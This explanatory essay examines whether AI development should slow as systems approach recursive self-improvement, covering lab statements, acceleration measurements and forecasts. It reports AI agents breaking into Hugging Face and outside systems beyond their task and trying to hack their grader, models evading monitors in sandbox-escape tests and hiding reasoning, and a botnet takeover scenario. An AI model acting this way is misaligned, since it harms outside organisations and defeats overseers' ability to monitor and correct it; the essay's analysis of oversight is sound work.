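# Whether AI development should slow as systems near recursive self-improvement

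## What OpenAI said about slowing, and what the terms mean

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI raised the question of whether the whole AI field should slow down as its systems get closer to improving themselves. It did so in part of one sentence in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), a short policy statement for general readers. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes to the next advance. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, capabilities could rise faster than people can test them or adapt to them, which is why arguments about the pace of AI often turn into arguments about RSI.

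OpenAI wrote cautiously about slowing. It said that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, as potentially catastrophic. It added that empirical work on safety and alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend, including in situations its training did not cover) can help with global decisions. Its example was "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems" as RSI approaches. Slowing appears only as one decision that safety research could inform. OpenAI did not say whether the field should slow. It named no capability level, date or test result at which the field should do so, and no body that would decide. Its next sentence said much more firmly that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without the ability to align and control them robustly. But that condition applies only to deployment,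 and a company could meet it while developing new models at full speed.

OpenAI then made five recommendations: shared safety standards and research among the frontier labs (the companies building the most capable models), public oversight in proportion to capabilities, a "resilience ecosystem" comparable to the cybersecurity industry, continuing measurement of AI's effects, and broad access to AI for individual adults. The statement did not call for a slowdown, though two of the recommendations come close. Under the first, OpenAI wanted labs to share ways of reducing "race dynamics". Under the second, it expected that a very fast arrival of superintelligence would require several governments to coordinate on self-improving AI, because ordinary regulation might not achieve much. It asked for minimal new regulation for most developers and for models about as capable as those available at the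 time.

### Three stages of automated research

Companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to very different amounts of automation, and OpenAI itself has used it inconsistently. In June 2026, OpenAI's blueprint for US law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reported "early signs" of RSI in existing systems and explained the term as AI development that AI itself accelerates. In September, OpenAI reported more automation but used the term more sparingly. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described AI agents doing research tasks that would take skilled people several days, but wrote, "This is not recursive self-improvement" (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He was applying a stricter standard, "fully autonomous" RSI, in which AI systems independently drive successive generations of more capable AI.

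The work that people still do distinguishes the stages better than the labels do. At the first stage, AI assists researchers. OpenAI calls an advanced assistant of this kind an automated research intern, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of building one. At the second stage, an automated AI researcher carries out larger projects with much less direction, while people supervise. OpenAI's target date for this is March 2028. At the third stage, full recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system can design and build its own successor without people.

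Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, also wrote of "full recursive self-improvement" in June 2026. The boundary is not perfectly sharp even there. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes the same post as saying that AI could build its successors "with little human input", which is a lower bar than building them with no human input.

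These definitions can be applied to a laboratory whose agents do most of the coding while people choose the research. Anthropic is one example: according to Fortune (2026), it reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. OpenAI described its own division of labor more fully in September. Its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. People set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

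Such a laboratory already meets the broad definition of RSI, since its models help to build better models, which will then help more. It is still at the first stage. Raising the share of AI-written code from 80% to 100% would not by itself move it to the second, because people would still decide what the code was for. It would reach the second stage once agents could take a research question, plan and run the project, and return results that people mainly had to review. Full RSI is a stricter standard, under which each generation of models would still be followed by a better one if all the researchers went home. Lehane said in September that full RSI was not happening.

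The distinction has practical weight because OpenAI had attached a halt to the last stage seven months before its November statement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for self-improvement:

- A model is "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, by comparison with 2024. OpenAI then requires stronger security.
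- A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would recognize this by either of two signs. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a rate it can sustain for several months. OpenAI is then to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

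So the company had a trigger for itself but offered none for the field. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both signs would come too late and that nobody can measure them properly. It proposes a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, with an independent body judging when that happens. The objection about lateness looks right, at least for the second sign. Three months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to fifteen months of progress, and OpenAI could be well into that period before it was sure the pace had risen that much. The "superhuman" agent should give earlier warning, but only if people inside the company agree on what counts as superhuman.

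### Pacing, pausing and stopping

"Slowing" can also mean several things. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. A pause is a temporary halt to a stated activity, such as one kind of training. A permanent stop would end the development of more capable systems.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by halting reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account of the pause, presents it as part of a temporary slowing in "the pace of scaling". Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned run was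 still on hold when the account was published on 18 August. A headline that OpenAI "paused development" would therefore be true of only some of the company's work.

Pacing is the loosest of these terms. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, defines it most exactly, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Most people who use the word specify neither a jurisdiction nor a capability level, and this has helped it spread. It became common through "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

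The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the statement's success partly to its vocabulary. Its drafters avoided "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and asked for the means to intervene later without calling for intervention now. People who disagreed about timing could therefore sign the same text. But a signature reveals little about what the signer would accept, and Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* reasonably begins by asking what "pacing" means.

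### The 2023 precedent

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and sketched two ways of doing it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers, backed by a new organization, "could collectively agree" to limit the growth of "AI capability at the frontier" to "a certain rate per year".

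This is a plain example of pacing, three years before the term became common. The three men raised it only as a possibility, one of "many ways" to coordinate, and proposed no figure and no unit for measuring capability. They were more specific about the organization, which would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the computing power used to train AI. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

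OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from earlier in 2023, is closer to the November 2025 sentence because it links slowing to self-improvement. OpenAI used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. It warned that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and judged that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important". Slowing might also be needed to give society time to adapt, it said, even if alignment did not require it. OpenAI also thought that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit growth in the compute used to create new models, which is easier to measure than capability.

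OpenAI's 2025 statement was a step back from this. It replaced "will likely be important" with the question of "whether", and it no longer included society's need to adapt among the reasons for slowing.

OpenAI has been more consistent in rejecting a permanent stop. In the earlier essay it called stopping AGI forever neither possible nor desirable. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that because the potential gains were so large, costs were falling and more developers were joining, a stop would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. In 2026 Lehane wrote of standards for when development should "slow or stop", but made the stop conditional on inadequate safeguards.

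### How the position moved in 2026

The first change was in who should act. On 26 April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In the June blueprint, the company argued that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI. Then on 8 June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for an international organization that could coordinate the leading efforts. They wrote that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The question had shifted from whether to slow to when, but they did not say what would establish the need.

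In the same post, they listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, which now means having AI work "in tandem" with OpenAI's researchers by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* found the call for a brake somewhat awkward beside such goals. The goals and the brake are compatible if others build and apply the brake later, which is roughly what Altman and Pachocki proposed.

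After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His reason was the same one from 2023, that society needs time to adjust to new capabilities. Pachocki signed the July statement, and OpenAI's official account supported it.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) no longer left the matter to a future institution. He judged that no lab's alignment and monitoring were good enough to justify much more scaling at full speed. "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace," he wrote, until shared safety bars exist. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where needed. This was the chief scientist's signed opinion, but Altman reposted it and called it important, according to The Next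 Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Three days later Lehane put part of it into policy language, saying that if OpenAI cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, the safety bars should come first.

OpenAI did not change the direction of its research. Pachocki wrote in the same essay that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he denied that a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers collectively.

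Altman's own remarks that month were more guarded. He told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could pace development alongside other labs but that some labs might not agree, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). On 12 September he backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "pace the frontier". Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could agree to slow down without legal risk.

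Altman published a longer post on X on the night of 13 September. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, as quoted by Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said progress would continue to be rapid, but accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, and thought the tradeoff worthwhile. As an example of what had changed, he said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough to take, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise capabilities significantly.

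Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported this as a decision to start slowing AI without waiting for Congress. Altman made a narrower claim, that OpenAI did not need a law or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", meaning public confidence that AI companies will act responsibly. Companies can begin using safety cases and independent auditors without either, which may slow them down as a side effect but does not commit them to any particular speed. The shared bars for deciding when to slow did not yet exist, and Lehane was asking governments that same week to establish them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Altman returned to the subject on 30 November and called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people.

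## How close AI is to automating its own research

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, nine days before OpenAI's November statement, Altman said the company expected to have an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). The deadline for the second goal is March 2028.

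In its November statement, OpenAI also wrote that systems able to solve very hard problems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It did not explain what the percentage measured, so the claim cannot be checked. Its other predictions are easier to check. It said AI would "soon" handle tasks that take a person days or weeks, make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and make more significant ones from 2028.

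The prediction about task length has held up fairly well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, tracks the length of software tasks that Claude models complete about half the time. For the best model, that length rose from four minutes of human work in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. By September, OpenAI was reporting success on some research tasks that take a skilled person a few days.

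OpenAI set its target for AI discoveries far too low. In May 2026, one of its internal models disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, The Decoder reported. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Both results are in mathematics rather than AI research. A computer can check a proof line by line, but testing a new training method takes costly experiments, and researchers may disagree about what the results mean.

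OpenAI announced in September that it had met its intern goal on schedule, based on its own definition and measurements. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks.

Altman and Pachocki's June post made OpenAI's 2028 goal more modest. It described the goal as work done in tandem with people and said only that AI might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by the deadline. The Decoder read this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The new goal is also easy to meet, since "a significant fraction" could describe the work that agents already do. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a more ambitious 2028 system that would set its own research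 questions and run experiments with less human input.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI's September figures mostly describe how much its staff use agents. The company added up how long the agents ran and converted the total into eight-hour days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 of these agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The ratio measures running time, although Kahn described it as three days of research output for each human day. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours that produce a useful result.

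Use was also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents' sessions succeeded, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But humans intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the count does not distinguish small corrections from interventions that kept the task from failing. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. The company did not expect overall progress to keep up with any of these measures.

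Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

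Tests against a fixed standard are more informative than either figure. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the same gain should not be expected in real training runs, but the results show that Claude now far outperforms people at this kind of task.

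In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they narrowed the performance gap between a strong model taught by a weak one and the same model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

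That leaves research judgment, or "taste", the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude was therefore useful for catching mistakes, but a researcher who always followed its advice would have given up many good decisions.

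Later evidence is more favorable to AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments to separate judgment from coding skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks is a small sample, and the models did not have to decide which tasks were worth doing. Still, the results weaken the case for treating taste as a lasting human advantage.

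### Why more output need not mean equally faster progress

Suppose that a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as slow as before. The whole then becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, f is 0.8 and s is 10, and the whole speeds up about 3.6 times. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the total gain could not exceed 5 times, because the remaining fifth would still take as long as it does now. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

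Under this formula, the speedup in research would be much smaller than Anthropic's code figure. If coding had been half of a researcher's job and really did become eight times faster, the whole job would go about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic's engineers already produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Similarly, more than 600 scientists in other fields, surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI but also having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

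The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, when in practice they do more of whatever has become easier. A team that can run twenty experiments for the effort of one may not need to choose them so carefully, in which case it gains more than the formula predicts. Or it may spend the saved time on experiments that aren't worth running.

AI now writes most of Google's new code, but the company's AI progress has not sped up to match. AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.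 The laboratory attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless he meant it in the broad sense, in which AI helps to build its successors. AI could then account for much of each improvement without improvements arriving any faster, if earlier methods were yielding less. The October report is better evidence on speed because it rests on an index that DeepMind tracks over time.

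### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR measured how fast the models were improving, which avoids having to infer progress from code output. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

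The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

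METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. The research group Epoch AI has found that capabilities can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Three of its four measures accelerated relative to the trend since 2023, apparently because developers had begun building "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

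The public data alone support some acceleration at Anthropic, but readers cannot check METR's claim that AI caused most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers who accept the claim are therefore relying on METR's judgment of the removed evidence.

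Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's best estimate in the private version of that report was just below 2, and it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of research, plausibly caused by AI, as a threshold. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

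Cotra also estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working, and the answer is far more than twice as fast:

- Better models come from two sources, more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
- Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
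- The easiest ideas go first, so holding the faster pace takes more and more labor. Cotra puts the speed-up now needed at about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match is only weak confirmation, because such self-reports are unreliable and each step of the calculation depends heavily on an assumption. But the calculation shows how staff could be right to feel that their work has changed completely while models improve only twice as fast.

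### When progress would keep accelerating

A doubled pace could simply stay doubled. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips, better software must produce further improvements faster than those improvements become harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought set out this condition in 2025, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

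In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the research done per month. Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. With r at 2, a first doubling that took twelve months would be followed by one of about eight and a half months and then one of six. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, even though no human is holding up the work. With r at 0.5, the same twelve months would be followed by twenty-four and then forty-eight.

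Eth and Davidson judged from past efficiency gains that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. But the need for computing power to run experiments makes the condition harder to meet. If research depends equally on labor and computing power, and computing power stays fixed, r has to exceed 2. As long as people do an essential part of the work, their contribution does not double when the software does, so the bottleneck formula still applies.

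The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes the opposing view, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". He argues that models do help to build better models, but friction in the process cancels much of the gain. OpenAI's data partly fit this view, since the company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power to matter more as other constraints ease. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding carries less weight because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Nobody has yet published a measurement of r inside a laboratory where AI does most of the research, and estimates from when people did most of it may not apply.

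### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts run from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are about different events. The earliest concern research inside a single company. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). His projection does not model what might interrupt the trend. OpenAI forecasts a much less demanding milestone for March 2028, with AI doing a significant fraction of research alongside people. Pachocki seems to regard the technical part as the easier one. "The core challenge of automating AI research is not 'getting there,'" he wrote in September, but keeping people involved in the process.

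Amodei argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, according to Brinsa. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Where recent progress has differed from expectations, it has been faster. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

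Other forecasts cover much more than AI research. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote on 13 November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade or more away, but AI's progress in mathematics did much to change that view. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

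The most distant dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a poll that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that milestone by years, so these dates do not contradict a forecast of automated AI research in 2028. They conflict with Patel's forecast for every field by 2030, but the respondents answered before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's assessment.

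## The arguments for and against slowing

The case for slowing AI development near recursive self-improvement (RSI) rests on four premises:

1. Automated research may make capabilities advance faster than people can oversee them.
2. Safety work does not keep up by default.
3. Extra time would make AI safer.
4. The gain in safety is worth the cost of the delay.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so an opponent has to refute only one. Much of the opposition in 2026 was to the fourth premise, from people who feared that China would use an American slowdown to catch up.

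### Research speed and oversight

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before gives this some support. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

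Faster research makes oversight harder because much of oversight takes human time. People have to find out what a new model can do, fix the weaknesses it exposes in other software, and decide whether to release it. Legislators need far longer to act. If new generations of models arrive twice as often, everyone has half as long to deal with each one.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the effects will come so fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On their view, even a large jump in capability would change most workplaces slowly. They recommend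 reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

This is a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs and productivity. It is less reassuring about accidents at AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they train it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and they could do harm without any other organization adopting them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the prospect of automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

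Others doubt that research is accelerating much. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that AI-written code suggested a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". He was right that the code figures alone prove little, but he spoke before METR's assessment.

### Whether safety work keeps up

OpenAI's main way of finding out whether its alignment training has worked is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted aims. In training, the company rewards a model for good results but tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gave three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this method less and less:

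- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, so it can no longer keep the reasoning fully separate from what it trains.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Models have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning down.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported similar changes in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments), recent models slipped past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier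 ones did. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Alignment training has its own weaknesses. A model rewarded for behaving well may do so only in situations like those in its training. Pachocki's example was the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. Developers can instead give a model good examples to learn from early on, but later training on very hard goals can teach it to compromise its principles to reach those goals. In the summer of 2026, agents from several leading companies broke into outside organizations' systems during tests.

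However, Pachocki reported that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz thought this was true in some ways and perhaps not in others, and asked for a more precise claim, such as a percentage fall in misbehavior on typical tasks. In *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, he noted that OpenAI's own safety report showed that chain-of-thought monitoring worked substantially less well for Astra than for Sol.

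A model can misbehave less often and still be harder to monitor. Weaker monitoring also weakens the evidence that the model behaves better, because a model that hid its intentions more skillfully could look better aligned in the same tests. Pachocki himself considered the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important than the methods. The report on Astra is therefore welcome but does little to show that safety work is keeping up.

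### What developers could do with more time

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behavior, which makes them far more useful to safety researchers. He believes that if developers had even an extra year or two to spend on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

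Slowing work on capabilities might slow work on safety too. In his history of the field, Pachocki describes progress on the two as closely intertwined. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, was also the key to making early AI assistants useful. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible because OpenAI had built reasoning models. Pachocki also thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI wants automated researchers to do much of this work, so slowing capabilities could delay that help.

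But researchers can do a great deal with existing models. For example, Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on a problem in supervising stronger models, and researchers could still give such agents more problems under a limit on new capabilities. They could also work on adapting the agents' method to full-sized models without a more capable system. The harder problem is that some failures may appear only in models more capable than today's. In that case, extra time would still help, but researchers would probably learn less in the second year than in the first.

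Waiting for automated alignment researchers also poses a problem, because they would need most of the skills of the automated researchers who would speed up capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that the two look like very similar points on the path of development. A company that builds such a system can partly choose what to use it for. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives priority to RSI and automated alignment research. Time gained by slowing would improve safety only if companies made similar choices in favor of safety.

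A complete pause could also lead to a jump in capabilities when training resumed, if chips and ideas had accumulated in the meantime. People would then have less time to react than under steady progress. Pacing reduces this danger because models keep improving. Amodei proposes a form of pacing that would let training continue but give companies and outside evaluators adequate time for safety work.

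### The cost of delay

The most obvious argument against slowing is that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly raise economic growth. He also has a personal reason to dislike delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation can weigh the lives lost to delay against the risk that AI kills everyone. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of more than 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 30 million lives. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9% should therefore accept the delay. For someone who puts the whole risk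 at one in a thousand, even eliminating it would not justify the delay on these grounds.

The calculation leaves out economic gains, lesser disasters and future generations. It probably overstates the medical harm from pacing, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and would still get better ones later.

Slowing may also delay the companies less than it seems. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company had also notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. Companies might lose little time overall by moving at a steadier pace that avoided such setbacks, though nobody knows how many it would have prevented.

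Pachocki considers defense the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He argues that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection, including against engineered pathogens. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has written about one such threat, "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power, beyond human control.

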